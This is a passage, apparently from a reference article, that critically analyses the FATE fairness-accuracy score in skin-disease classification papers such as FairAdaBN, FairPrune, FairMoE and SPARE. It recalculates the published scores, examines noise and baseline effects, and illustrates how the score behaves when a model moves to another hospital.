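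On the clinic images, the largest gap was between age groups, at 18.2 points of balanced accuracy. The researchers did not report this gap on handheld images, so the 11-point fall in the average could mean that every age group lost about the same or that older patients lost far more. This omission is serious because handheld cameras are useful mainly where people have little access to eye clinics.

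*FairEnc* (2026) describes a glaucoma model designed to treat groups equally and trained on SLO images. The method improved both accuracy and fairness on these images. The researchers then fitted a simple classifier on top of the model for colour photographs from a different dataset. On the photographs, it had the smallest demographic parity and equalised-odds gaps of the methods they compared, for both sex and age, but it was no longer the most accurate. The two datasets also had different patients, so the camera may not be the cause. Even so, a fairness method that doesn't reduce accuracy on one dataset can reduce it on another, and any score that combines accuracy and fairness, such as FATE, may then rank the same methods differently.

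## How FATE was built and what its first results show

*FairAdaBN*, by Xu and colleagues, introduced FATE along with a method for training fairer skin-disease models. They compared the new method with an ordinary model and five existing methods. It had the highest FATE on both of their datasets, but on one of them it was also the least accurate of the seven models. The published figures are detailed enough to show how the score produced that ranking. All recalculations in this section are this reference's own.

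### The method and the test data

FairAdaBN changes batch normalisation, a standard step in image networks. During training, a network processes images in small batches. At many layers, batch normalisation subtracts the batch average from each value, divides by the standard deviation, and rescales the result with two learned numbers. FairAdaBN does this separately for each subgroup, while the groups share the rest of the network. This is meant to align the two groups' features without training a separate model for each group on only part of the data. The paper acknowledges the drawback that a clinic must supply the patient's skin tone or sex every time it uses the model.

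The method also adds a penalty during training. For each diagnosis, it takes the share of each group that receives the diagnosis, squares the difference between the two shares, and adds up the squares. This pushes the model towards demographic parity rather than equal error rates. If a disease is more common in one group, even a perfect model incurs the penalty.

The team tested the method on two public collections. They sorted the 16,577 photographs in Fitzpatrick-17k into nine diagnostic categories and split them into light skin (types I to III) and dark skin (types IV to VI), in a ratio of about 7 to 3. They split the 25,331 close-up images of skin lesions in ISIC 2019 by sex. The ordinary model did better on dark skin than on light skin, and for women than for men.

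Labels in Fitzpatrick-17k are not fully reliable. According to *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024), the images come from two online atlases. Two dermatologists checked 504 of them and judged 69.0% clearly diagnostic of the labelled disease and 3.4% mislabelled.

Xu and colleagues ran every experiment three times. They split each collection at random, using 60% of the images for training, 20% for choosing the best version of each model and 20% for testing. The test images therefore came from the same sources as the training images, not from an outside site. Training on one atlas and testing on the other would have been a simple first check of whether the models work on images from a new source.

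### Three gaps for many diagnoses

FATE can use any of three fairness gaps. With several possible diagnoses, each gap starts from a comparison within one diagnosis, such as melanoma:

- **EOpp1** compares the groups' sensitivity, the share of melanomas that the model labels as melanoma.
- **EOpp0** compares the share of other lesions that the model correctly does not label as melanoma.
- **EOdd** combines the differences in sensitivity and in the false-positive rate.

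The FairAdaBN paper gives these formulas only for a yes-or-no diagnosis. *FairPrune* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of the same two collections, extends them to many diagnoses by adding up the absolute differences for each diagnosis. But its printed values look more like averages than sums. On ISIC 2019, the average sensitivity of its ordinary model differed by 4.9 points between the sexes, and EOpp1 was 4.97 points. A sum over eight or nine diagnoses would have to be several times larger.

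Their formula for EOdd has a more serious problem. It adds the difference in sensitivity to the difference in false-positive rate before taking the absolute value, so the two can cancel. Suppose a model's sensitivity for melanoma is 10 percentage points higher in women than in men, and its false-positive rate is 10 points lower. The model serves women better in both respects, but EOdd is zero. Xu and colleagues don't say how they combined the two differences, but their figures fit this formula. For the ordinary model on ISIC 2019, EOdd was slightly smaller than EOpp1, which can happen when the differences partly cancel.

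These are the main results, in percentages and percentage points:

| | Fitzpatrick-17k, ordinary | Fitzpatrick-17k, FairAdaBN | ISIC 2019, ordinary | ISIC 2019, FairAdaBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.53 | 84.72 | 92.52 | 89.11 |
| F1 | 78.41 | 73.31 | 82.60 | 74.18 |
| EOpp0 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| EOpp1 | 10.40 | 7.67 | 6.12 | 4.85 |
| EOdd | 10.54 | 7.73 | 6.02 | 4.76 |

### The formula

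The score compares a mitigated model (m) with the baseline model (b):

**FATE = (ACC_m − ACC_b) ÷ ACC_b − λ × (FC_m − FC_b) ÷ FC_b**

ACC is accuracy, and FC is the chosen fairness gap. The first term is the relative change in accuracy. The second is the relative change in the gap, subtracted so that a smaller gap raises the score. The weight λ sets how much the gap counts. Xu and colleagues intended users to choose λ for their own application, but set it to 1 "for simplification".

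For Fitzpatrick-17k and EOpp0, accuracy fell by 2.81 points, or 3.21% of 87.53. The gap fell by 0.52 points, or 52% of 1.00. FATE is therefore −3.21 + 52 = 48.79 in hundredths, the unit of the published table. This is the paper's headline result, more than twice the next-best score of 20.63. (The paper's introduction gives that second figure as 22.63, but the table and the formula both give 20.63.)

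FATE is positive when the relative reduction in the gap, times λ, exceeds the relative loss of accuracy. The baseline scores zero. Xu and colleagues take a negative score as a sign that a method is not beneficial.

FATE subtracts a penalty for lost accuracy, which a fairness gap alone does not include. Both terms in the score are proportions, so their units cancel. A study can therefore add up its gaps over diagnoses or average them without changing the score, as long as it uses the same method for both models.

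Xu and colleagues illustrate the score with a graph that has the gap on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A sloping line through the baseline's point marks all the combinations with a FATE of zero, and models to the left of it have positive scores. The score is always positive for a model that is both fairer and more accurate than the baseline, and always negative for one that is worse in both respects. If a model gains in one respect and loses in the other, the sign of its score depends on the slope of the line.

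With λ = 1, the line also passes through the corner of the graph where accuracy and the gap are both zero. A model that misdiagnosed every patient in both groups would have a FATE of zero, the same as the baseline, because its accuracy and its gap would both be 100% lower than the baseline's.

### How much accuracy a point of gap is worth

The slope of the line is an exchange rate. FATE stays the same when the two relative changes balance, which gives

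**change in accuracy = λ × (ACC_b ÷ FC_b) × change in gap.**

| Dataset | Gap used | Points of accuracy that offset one point of gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick-17k | EOpp0 | 87.5 |
| Fitzpatrick-17k | EOpp1 | 8.4 |
| Fitzpatrick-17k | EOdd | 8.3 |
| ISIC 2019 | EOpp0 | 108.8 |
| ISIC 2019 | EOpp1 | 15.1 |
| ISIC 2019 | EOdd | 15.4 |

These rates follow from the size of the baseline's gap, not from anyone's deliberate choice. The smaller the gap, the more accuracy a developer can give up to close it, so the score favors fairness methods most when the baseline is least unfair.

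EOpp0 has the highest rates because its values are small. With nine categories, each image is a negative example for eight of them, so a model that misclassifies 12.5% of images has an average false-positive rate of only about 1.6%. This leaves little room for a gap between groups.

Part of the contrast between 87.5 and 8.4 comes from the units. If one group's false-positive rate were one point higher in all nine categories, about eight more of every 100 images in that group would get a wrong label. So if the EOpp0 figure is an average, one point of it can correspond to about eight points of accuracy in one group. On that reading, the formula still gives it roughly 11 times as much weight.

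At the headline rate, FairAdaBN's accuracy on Fitzpatrick-17k could have fallen to 42% before its FATE reached zero. A model that gave every patient the same diagnosis would have no fairness gap by any of the three measures. If that diagnosis were right for half the patients, the model's FATE would be 57, higher than FairAdaBN's 49. Anyone who also checked the accuracy would reject such a model, so Xu and colleagues' advice to read FATE alongside other measures is important.

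A lower λ would change the results. With λ at about 0.12, one point of accuracy would count as much as one point of EOpp1 on Fitzpatrick-17k. FairAdaBN's 2.81-point loss in accuracy would then roughly cancel out its 2.73-point reduction in EOpp1.

A FATE score also depends on the baseline model. Xu and colleagues applied their method to VGG-19, another image network, and report a FATE of 18.06 for EOpp0 against the ordinary VGG-19. But the resulting model had an accuracy of 83.55% and a gap of 1.09, both worse than the ordinary ResNet-152 in the table above (87.53% and 1.00). A clinic choosing between these two models would want to compare them directly, and against the ordinary ResNet-152, the modified VGG-19 has a FATE of about −14.

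### Accuracy, F1 or errors

The formula depends just as much on which measure of accuracy is used. In *Achieving Fairness Through Channel Pruning for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis*, Kong et al. (2024) say the accuracy term can be precision (the share of positive results that are correct), recall (also called sensitivity), or F1, which combines the two. They use F1, as does *Achieve Fairness without Demographics for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis* (2024).

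On ISIC 2019, FairAdaBN lowered accuracy by 3.4 points but F1 by 8.4, possibly because accuracy fell most on the less common diagnoses. The paper has no results by diagnosis to confirm this. The next table gives FairAdaBN's FATE with three versions of the first term. In the last column, the first term is the relative increase in the error rate (100% minus accuracy), which counts against the model.

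| Dataset | Gap used | FATE with accuracy | FATE with F1 | FATE with error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick-17k | EOpp0 | 48.8 | 45.5 | 29.5 |
| Fitzpatrick-17k | EOpp1 | 23.0 | 19.7 | 3.7 |
| Fitzpatrick-17k | EOdd | 23.5 | 20.2 | 4.1 |
| ISIC 2019 | EOpp0 | 15.1 | 8.6 | −26.8 |
| ISIC 2019 | EOpp1 | 17.1 | 10.6 | −24.8 |
| ISIC 2019 | EOdd | 17.2 | 10.7 | −24.7 |

Using F1 lowers the ISIC scores by around 40% and changes which method ranks first. EnD, an existing method, scores 13.9 for EOpp1 and 13.8 for EOdd on ISIC 2019, ahead of FairAdaBN. EnD reduced EOpp1 almost as much as FairAdaBN did (to 5.18) and lost only 0.4 points of accuracy. On Fitzpatrick-17k, GroupDRO narrowly overtakes FairAdaBN for EOpp1, 20.3 to 19.7.

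The last column uses a nonstandard form of FATE to show an imbalance in the original. Because a fairness gap is a small number and accuracy is a large one, the same change is a much larger percentage of the gap than of the accuracy. On ISIC 2019, FairAdaBN's error rate rose from 7.48% to 10.89%, an increase of 46%, but this counts as only a 3.7% loss of accuracy in the original formula. If the first term uses error rates instead, both terms start from small numbers, and all three ISIC scores become negative.

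The ranking also places methods that lose accuracy for a large gain in fairness above methods that improve both slightly. On Fitzpatrick-17k, the existing method CFair had slightly higher accuracy than the ordinary model (87.91%) and slightly smaller gaps by all three measures. Its FATE for EOpp0 is 7.4, less than a sixth of FairAdaBN's. CFair's gains were small enough to be due to chance, but the scores alone do not show that FairAdaBN lost accuracy and CFair did not.

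Some of the FATE scores that Xu and colleagues report don't match the accuracy and gap figures in the same table. For CFair on Fitzpatrick-17k, the table gives 10.03, 12.15 and 10.09, but the scores should be 7.4, 5.9 and 3.9. On ISIC 2019, the scores for Resampling, which balances the groups in the training data, are −2.48 for EOpp1 and −5.49 for EOdd. These should be about +8.0 and +4.6, because accuracy rose and both gaps shrank. GroupDRO's scores for the same two gaps should be about −11 instead of −23 and −22. FairAdaBN stays in first place after these corrections, but Resampling's two scores change from negative to positive, and the sign of a FATE score is supposed to show whether a method helped.

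### Noise in three runs

The fairness results varied a lot between runs. On Fitzpatrick-17k, EOpp1 averaged 7.67 for FairAdaBN, with a standard deviation of 3.86, and 10.40 for the ordinary model, with a standard deviation of 1.43. A FairAdaBN run with an EOpp1 one standard deviation above average would have a FATE of −14, and a run one standard deviation below would have a FATE of +60.

The table gives approximate 95% intervals for the changes on Fitzpatrick-17k, treating the three runs of each model as independent.

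| Measure | Change with FairAdaBN | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −2.8 points | −3.7 to −1.9 |
| EOpp0 | −0.5 points | −1.2 to +0.2 |
| EOpp1 | −2.7 points | −11 to +6 |

The loss of accuracy is clear. The reduction in EOpp0 is likely but not certain, and the change in EOpp1 could easily be chance. FATE gives most of its weight to the least certain changes. Noise in the baseline also affects every method's score, because the baseline's gap is the divisor. If the ordinary model's EOpp0 had been one standard deviation lower, at 0.70, the headline score would have been 28 instead of 49.

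Chance can also produce large differences between groups when a diagnosis has few test images. Suppose a diagnosis has 100 test images, 30 of dark skin and 70 of light skin, and the model's true sensitivity is 80% in both groups. The measured sensitivities would still differ by about 7 percentage points on average. If the published EOpp1 is an average of such absolute differences, a perfectly fair model could have a value not far below FairAdaBN's 7.67.

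The researchers' own follow-up tests raise more doubt about the headline. They varied α, the weight of the training penalty, and tried each half of the method separately:

| Version, Fitzpatrick-17k | Accuracy | EOpp0 | EOpp1 | FATE for EOpp0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 87.53 | 1.00 | 10.40 | 0 |
| Separate normalisation only | 87.18 | 1.07 | 9.33 | −7.9 |
| Penalty only | 85.02 | 1.39 | 15.30 | −42 |
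| Both, α = 0.1 | 84.82 | 1.26 | 13.39 | −29.1 |
| Both, α = 1 | 84.72 | 0.48 | 7.67 | 48.8 |
| Both, α = 2 | 84.57 | 1.10 | 8.53 | −13.4 |

(The paper prints the penalty-only score as +42.15, but the gap grew and accuracy fell, so the minus sign must be missing.)

Only one of the five altered versions has a smaller EOpp0 than the ordinary model. Accuracy hardly differs between the three values of α, but EOpp0 is half the ordinary model's at one value and larger than the ordinary model's at the other two. If the penalty had a steady effect, EOpp0 would probably change more smoothly with α. The researchers chose α = 1 because it had the best fairness and FATE scores, apparently in these same results. Picking the best of several noisy results tends to make it look better than it is.

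Separate normalisation alone looks more promising than the full method for EOpp1. It closed the gap by 1.07 points and lowered accuracy by 0.35 points, which is about three points of gap closed per point of accuracy lost, compared with about one for the full method. The full method still has the higher FATE score (23.0 against 9.9) because FATE adds the changes in fairness and accuracy instead of dividing one by the other.

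Accuracy can also fall much more for a similar FATE score. With DenseNet-121, a third network, FairAdaBN lowered accuracy from 87.32% to 80.40% and F1 from 77.37% to 65.25%. Its FATE score for EOpp1 was 21.8, almost the same as with ResNet-152, where accuracy fell less than half as much. Xu and colleagues mention the larger drop as a matter for future work.

### Positive scores when both groups lose

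The idea for FATE came from face recognition. In *PASS*, Dhar, Gleason and colleagues (2021) wanted to reduce differences by sex and skin tone in software that decides whether two photographs show the same person. Their "bias performance coefficient" is the relative reduction in bias minus the relative drop in the share of matching pairs that the software recognises. FATE has the same form, with an optional weight on fairness.

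One of their comparisons shows how such a score can mislead. At several thresholds, they tested a method from earlier research that hides the hair in every photograph. At a threshold that allows one false match in 1,000, the share of matching pairs recognised fell from 96.9% to 93.3% for men and from 95.6% to 92.8% for women. Because the gap shrank from 1.3 points to 0.5, the method scored 0.565 (56.5 in FATE's units), the best result of any method at that threshold, even though accuracy fell for both sexes. At a threshold of one false match in 100,000, the gap grew from about 2 points to 41.5, and the method scored −19.1.

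Skin-disease models can show the same pattern. In *FairPrune*, Wu and colleagues remove the parts of a trained network that matter more to the better-served group than to the other. They publish results for each group:

| Dataset | Group | Recall, ordinary | Recall, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick-17k | Dark skin | 58.1% | 51.9% |
| Fitzpatrick-17k | Light skin | 49.5% | 47.7% |
| ISIC 2019 | Women | 73.3% | 67.4% |
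| ISIC 2019 | Men | 68.4% | 67.5% |

Recall fell in all four groups. The gap closed because recall fell more in the better-served groups, which is known as levelling down. FATE is +44 on Fitzpatrick-17k and +93 on ISIC 2019 if the accuracy term is average recall and the gap is the difference in recall. Precision rose slightly for both skin-tone groups, but the model missed more disease in each.

Xu and colleagues don't report results for each group, so it is impossible to tell how far FairAdaBN's smaller gaps came about in the same way. Overall accuracy on Fitzpatrick-17k fell by 2.81 points, so at least one group lost at least that much. About 30% of the images show dark skin. If accuracy did not change for light-skinned patients, the worse-served group, it must have fallen by about 9 points for dark-skinned patients. If it fell by less than that for dark-skinned patients, it must have fallen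 for light-skinned patients, whom the method was supposed to help.

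## How later skin-disease papers use FATE

Five later skin-disease papers each present a method for reducing fairness gaps and use FATE to compare it with others:

- AttEN, from *Achieve Fairness without Demographics for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis*, needs no record of patients' skin tone or sex during training. It separates features of the diseased area from features of the surrounding skin, and discourages the model from relying on the skin.
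- SCP-FairPrune, from Kong et al., starts with the FairPrune model and removes the parts of the network that best distinguish the patient groups.
- FairDD, from Luo and Gu (2024), in *FairDD*, trains on one patient group after the other.
- FairMoE, from Xu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Rather Than Eliminating*, has two versions of each layer, one for each group, and a router that chooses between them for each image.
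- SPARE, from Xu, Duan and colleagues, in *Rethinking fairness in medical imaging* (2026), trains a separate model for each group and gives more weight to the images that are most useful for that group.

FairMoE and SPARE come from a different group than the one that introduced FATE, despite the shared surname. Yiyu Shi of the University of Notre Dame co-authored every paper on this list except FairDD.

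| Method | Baseline (ordinary model) | Accuracy measure | λ | Groups in ISIC 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttEN | ResNet-18 and VGG-11 | F1 | 1, also 0 to 10 | Sex |
| SCP-FairPrune | VGG-11 (Fitzpatrick-17k), ResNet-18 (ISIC) | F1 | 1 | Sex |
| FairDD | Same figures as FairAdaBN's ResNet-152 | Accuracy | 1 | Age, according to the paper |
| FairMoE | ResNet-18 (Fitzpatrick-17k), VGG-11 (ISIC) | F1 | 1, judging by its scores | Age |
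| SPARE | ResNet-18 and VGG-11 | F1 | 1 | Age |

All five papers use Fitzpatrick-17k, divided into light and dark skin, and ISIC 2019. They report FATE for all three gaps (EOpp0, EOpp1 and EOdd). None tests a model on images from an outside site.

The papers report FATE in three different units, so all scores below are in hundredths, as in the FairAdaBN paper. The recalculated scores, intervals and chance estimates are this reference's own.

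### FairAdaBN's score in different papers

FairAdaBN appears in the comparison tables of all five papers. On Fitzpatrick-17k, its score varies widely:

| Where the score appears | Network | Diagnoses | FATE, EOpp0 | FATE, EOpp1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairAdaBN paper | ResNet-152 | 9 | 48.8 | 23.0 |
| SCP-FairPrune paper | VGG-11 | 114 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| AttEN paper | VGG-11 | 114 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| AttEN paper | ResNet-18 | 114 | 1.1 | 8.1 |
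| FairMoE paper | ResNet-18 | 114 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| SPARE paper | VGG-11 | 114 | 4.4 | 0.1 |

Xu and colleagues sorted images into nine broad categories and measured accuracy, while the other papers in the table used 114 separate conditions and F1. The baselines also differ, even between papers that use the same network and image collection.

For example, the ordinary ResNet-18 had an F1 of about 50.1% and an EOpp1 of 27.8 points in the AttEN paper, but 46.8% and 33.2 points in the FairMoE paper. FairMoE reached 50.2% and 28.5 points, which gives it a FATE of 21.4 against that paper's baseline. Against the AttEN paper's baseline, the same results would score −2.3. This shows how much the score depends on the baseline. It doesn't show that FairMoE is worse than an ordinary network, because the two papers may have used different test images.

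F1 also depends on how common a disease is. A model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% has an F1 of 59% if one patient in ten is ill and 79% if three in ten are. Xu, Duan and colleagues compared F1 between patient groups, and acknowledged that such comparisons can mislead after a conference reviewer raised this objection. The same problem affects comparisons between datasets.

Luo and Gu did use accuracy, and their figures for the ordinary model and six other methods are identical to those in the FairAdaBN paper, including the standard deviations. Their table therefore repeats the incorrect FATE scores for CFair, Resampling and GroupDRO described in the previous section. Luo and Gu also say they divided the ISIC 2019 patients by age, but the baseline's gaps are between the sexes. If FairDD's gaps are between age groups, its ISIC scores compare age gaps with sex gaps. "Age"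 may be a mistake, since the paper elsewhere uses sex as its example of a grouping.

FATE scores from two papers can be compared when the baseline and the measures match. The FairMoE and SPARE papers give identical figures for the ordinary ResNet-18 on Fitzpatrick-17k. Xu, Duan and colleagues report that SPARE's FATE for EOpp1 is 36.1% higher than the next-best method's, but their comparison excludes FairMoE. FairMoE scored 21.4 in the group's earlier paper, slightly above SPARE's 20.0.

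### Dividing by a gap close to zero

A tiny change in the gap can produce a high score if the baseline's gap was already tiny. This happened in the Fitzpatrick-17k results of Kong et al., where the ordinary VGG-11 had an EOpp0 of only 0.0013. FairPrune lowered it by 0.0005, to 0.0008, while F1 fell from 0.510 to 0.483. The calculation is:

- Change in F1: −0.027 ÷ 0.510 = −5.3%
- Change in EOpp0: −0.0005 ÷ 0.0013 = −38.5%
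- FATE: −5.3 + 38.5 = 33.2

This is by far the highest EOpp0 score in the table, although FairPrune's F1 was lower than the ordinary model's in both skin-tone groups.

If a fifth of the collection is used for testing, about 1,000 of the roughly 3,300 test images show dark skin, and a change of 0.0005 corresponds to about half an image per condition in that group. Chance alone could produce a gap larger than the baseline's EOpp0 of 0.0013. A model that gets about half the diagnoses wrong and treats both groups identically would still have a measured EOpp0 of about 0.002.

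The next table shows what FATE would be for the same 0.0005 reduction and 5.3% loss of F1, but with the baseline gaps from other papers.

| Baseline | EOpp0 | Relative reduction | FATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, SCP-FairPrune paper | 0.0013 | 38.5% | 33.2 |
| VGG-11, AttEN paper | 0.0030 | 16.7% | 11.4 |
| VGG-11, SPARE paper | 0.0032 | 15.6% | 10.3 |
| ResNet-152, FairAdaBN paper | 0.0100 | 5.0% | −0.3 |

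A small denominator also makes mistakes hard to notice. On ISIC 2019, Kong et al. report an EOpp0 of 0.006 for the ordinary ResNet-18, but their FATE scores are consistent with a baseline of 0.06. The likely cause is a misplaced decimal point. The correct figure is probably 0.006, because the AttEN paper reports 0.0058 for the same network and grouping.

The error makes every method look excellent, with scores from 82 to 93, when the correct scores range from −38 to +18. HSIC, an existing method, widened the gap from 0.006 to 0.008 and lowered F1, so its score should be −38, but the published score is 82. SCP-FairPrune's published score is 90, and it should be about zero. Kong et al. base their main claims on EOpp1 and EOdd, which this error does not affect.

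### FairMoE's gains of 46% and 104%

Xu, Duan and colleagues report that FairMoE's FATE on Fitzpatrick-17k is 46% higher than SCP-FairPrune's for EOpp0 and 104% higher for EOdd. By their own table, the 46% belongs to EOpp1. The underlying changes are much smaller:

| Measure | SCP-FairPrune | FairMoE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 47.6% | 50.2% | +2.6 points |
| EOpp0 | 0.30 points | 0.30 points | 0 |
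| EOpp1 | 28.9 points | 28.5 points | −0.4 points |
| EOdd | 16.4 points | 15.4 points | −1.0 point |
| FATE for EOpp0 | 4.9 | 10.5 | +114% |
| FATE for EOpp1 | 14.7 | 21.4 | +46% |
| FATE for EOdd | 10.6 | 21.7 | +105% |

Both models have the same EOpp0 gap, so the 114% increase in that score comes entirely from F1. For EOpp1, F1 accounts for more than four-fifths of the increase.

FATE is itself calculated from percentage changes, and the percentage increase from one method's FATE to another's depends heavily on how close the first score is to zero. For example, FairMoE's FATE for EOpp0 is 15 times FairAdaBN's (10.5 against 0.7), although the two methods have the same EOpp0 gap and FairMoE's F1 is only 10% higher. Using SCP-FairPrune as the baseline compares FairMoE with it directly, and gives FairMoE a FATE of 6.8 for EOpp1 and 11.6 for EOdd.

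FairMoE may still be the better model. Its F1 was 52.2% for dark skin and 48.6% for light skin, compared with 49.0% and 44.9% for the ordinary ResNet-18. The gap in average recall between the groups grew from 4.3 to 5.7 points, but only because recall rose more for dark skin than for light skin. These figures are more useful to a clinic than a 104% increase in FATE.

### How uncertain the scores are

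The AttEN paper is the only one of the five to give standard deviations for FATE, based on three random splits of the data. With ResNet-18 on ISIC 2019, AttEN scored 51.3 for EOpp1, with a standard deviation of 13.3 and an approximate 95% interval of 18 to 84, so the improvement is probably real. For EOpp0 it scored 4.8, with an interval of −21 to 30, so the method may have made no difference or made things worse.

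Luo and Gu give a standard deviation for each gap but not for FATE. On Fitzpatrick-17k, EOpp0 averaged 1.00 points for the ordinary model, with a standard deviation of 0.30, and 0.48 points for FairDD, with a standard deviation of 0.07. FairDD's published FATE for EOpp0 is 51.

If each average comes from three runs, the ordinary model's true average could be between about 0.25 and 1.75 points. At the low end, FairDD would have widened the gap. Fieller's method, a standard way to find an interval for a ratio of two estimates, gives a 95% interval for FATE of roughly −80 to +70. The interval extends much further below the published score than above it because decreasing the denominator changes the ratio more than increasing it by the same amount.

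The evidence for EOpp1 is stronger. The ordinary model averaged 10.40 points and FairDD averaged 5.73, each with a standard deviation of 1.43. FATE is 44, with an interval of roughly 15 to 75.

Averaging FATE scores from several splits can reverse the sign. In the AttEN paper's VGG-11 results for ISIC 2019, an existing method called FDKD had a smaller average EOpp0 than the ordinary model (0.68 points against 0.71) and a higher F1 for both sexes, but its average FATE was −5.3, with a standard deviation of 58.9.

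A made-up example with two splits shows how this can happen. Suppose the gap rises from 0.5 to 0.75 points in one split and falls from 0.9 to 0.6 in the other. The average gap falls from 0.70 to 0.675, but the relative changes are +50% and −33%, which average to an 8% increase. The split with the smaller baseline gap has more influence on the average relative change.

The chance differences described in the previous section are larger when there are more diagnoses. In Fitzpatrick-17k, with 114 conditions and about 3,300 test images, a typical condition has 29 images, about nine of which show dark skin. Even if a model's true sensitivity were 50% in both groups, the measured sensitivities would differ by about 16 points on average. The ordinary models' EOpp1 on this dataset ranges from 28 to 36 points, so a large part of it may be chance.

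Repeated splits of one collection don't capture all of this uncertainty. The papers by Kong et al. and by Xu, Duan and colleagues report no standard deviations. One reviewer of Kong et al. asked for significance tests because some differences were small, and another asked for means and standard deviations instead of results from a single run.

### Using FATE within one paper

FATE is easier to defend as a way to rank methods within one paper. If the paper uses the same baseline, test images and measures for every method, the baseline affects the ranking only by setting how much accuracy counts relative to fairness.

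FairMoE, for example, has the highest F1 and the smallest EOpp1 and EOdd of the six models in its Fitzpatrick-17k table, so it would have the highest FATE score for those two gaps with any positive λ. It also ranks first for EOpp0, but FairQuantize would rank first if λ were above about 1.36. FairQuantize, which stores parts of the network at lower numerical precision, has a slightly smaller EOpp0 gap than FairMoE (0.0028 against 0.0030) but a lower F1 (46.1% against 50.2%).

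The AttEN paper tests this by varying λ from 0 to 10, using ResNet-18 and EOdd. It reports that AttEN always has the highest score on ISIC 2019 and usually does on Fitzpatrick-17k. But based on the paper's averages, another method, MFD, should come first on ISIC when λ is zero, because its F1 is slightly higher. AttEN overtakes MFD once λ reaches about 0.02, so its lead hardly depends on the choice of weight.

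Most of these papers also helpfully print results for each group. In the table from Kong et al., SCP-FairPrune raised F1 for light skin from 47.3% to 49.2% and left it almost unchanged for dark skin, while FairPrune lowered F1 for both groups. Readers can see from those rows that FairPrune's high EOpp0 score is misleading.

The ranking also depends on a fair comparison between the models. The reviewer who objected to F1 said that FairMoE probably has many more parameters than the ordinary ResNet-18, so its advantage could come from its size. The same reviewer warned that ISIC 2019 contains many duplicate images, which could put copies of test images in the training data. Xu, Duan and colleagues did not address the duplicates in their reply. They said that FairMoE takes more computation to train but about the same to run, because it uses only one expert for each image.

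### What FairDD means by a domain

FairDD uses "domain-incremental learning", a technique for training a model in stages as new kinds of data arrive. The domains in FairDD are patient groups, not hospitals or devices.

On Fitzpatrick-17k, the model first trains on images of dark skin, then on images of light skin together with up to 300 stored images from the first stage. A frozen copy of the earlier model guides the new one so that it does not forget what it learned. Luo and Gu also blend pairs of images to create extra training examples and use much the same fairness penalty as FairAdaBN.

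The order of the stages matters a great deal:

| Order of training | Accuracy | EOpp0 | FATE for EOpp0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark skin, then light skin | 86.56% | 0.47 points | 51.9 |
| Light skin, then dark skin | 85.41% | 1.47 points | −49.4 |

Accuracy differs by only about one point between the two orders, but FATE differs by 101. Anyone who used the method on another collection would have to choose the order again, and the better one might be different.

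Both groups' images come from the same collection, and both groups appear in training and testing, so the test involves no planned change of hospital or device. The researchers could study such a change in a separate experiment by treating a second hospital as the next stage and measuring each group's results at both hospitals.

The SPARE paper uses the word "domain" in a similar way: "each demographic group can be framed as its own domain". It distinguishes its work from research on keeping a model fair after the model moves to a new environment.

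## What FATE shows when the hospital or device changes

None of the skin-disease papers that use FATE tests a model at an outside site, but the formula shows how the score would behave there. FATE compares two models on one set of patients, so a score from the hospital that supplied the training data doesn't measure how the models compare at another hospital. The second hospital can calculate its own score, but even that can hide a large loss. Calculations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is cited. FATE scores are in hundredths, with the fairness weight λ set to 1.

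### One method at two hospitals

In this invented example, developers compare a baseline model with a version altered to reduce its fairness gap, which is the difference in accuracy between two patient groups of equal size.

| Model and hospital | Accuracy | Gap | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, home | 88% | 10 points | 93% | 83% |
| Mitigated, home | 86% | 5 points | 88.5% | 83.5% |
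| Baseline, new hospital | 80% | 12 points | 86% | 74% |
| Mitigated, new hospital | 74% | 14 points | 81% | 67% |

These figures give three different FATE scores, depending on which results are compared:

| Comparison | Accuracy term | Gap term | FATE | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigated and baseline, both at home | −2.3 | +50 | +48 | Did the method help where the developers built the model? |
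| Mitigated and baseline, both at the new hospital | −7.5 | −16.7 | −24 | Does the method help here? |
| Mitigated at the new hospital, baseline at home | −15.9 | −40 | −56 | How do these results compare with the original ones? |

Papers publish the first kind of score. Here it would lead a developer to choose the mitigated model, even though that model is less accurate than the baseline for both groups at the new hospital. The second score would reveal the problem, but it requires test results from the new hospital. The third combines the effect of the method with the effect of the move to the new hospital. Of its 56 points, 29 come from the move, which also made the baseline less accurate and less fair, and the other 27 come from using the mitigated model instead of the baseline.

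Comparing each model with its own results at its home hospital would also be misleading. The baseline would score −29 and the mitigated model −194, mostly because the mitigated model's gap was so small at home. If the mitigated model had instead reached 80% accuracy and a 10-point gap at the new hospital, it would be the better choice there, with a FATE of +17 against the baseline. But it would still score −107 against its own home results, far below the baseline's −29.

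FATE has almost certainly changed sign with real patients, as it does in the table. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted an intensive-care model to equalise its errors across age bands. In the general units, this cut the accuracy gap from about 7 points to 0.8, a gap term of about +89, so FATE was positive unless accuracy fell by almost nine-tenths. In the heart units, it widened the gap from 7 points to 11.4, a gap term of −63. Raising accuracy there from the unadjusted model's 79.7% to 100% would have added only 25, so FATE was negative whatever the adjusted model's accuracy.

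FATE can also stay the same when accuracy and fairness both get worse, because it depends only on the ratios of the mitigated model's accuracy and gap to the baseline's. If the baseline in the invented example had an accuracy of 66% and a gap of 20 points at the new hospital, and the mitigated model had 64.5% and 10 points, FATE would be +48, the same as at the original hospital, even though accuracy would be more than 20 points lower and the gap twice as large.

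The choice of baseline matters even when both models are tested at the new hospital. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) describes a risk model trained at academic medical centres, where a minority group makes up 10% of patients, and used in a region where that group makes up 30%. Ordinary training gives the group too little weight for the region. A fairness method may happen to give it more weight, and so appear to improve accuracy without a trade-off.

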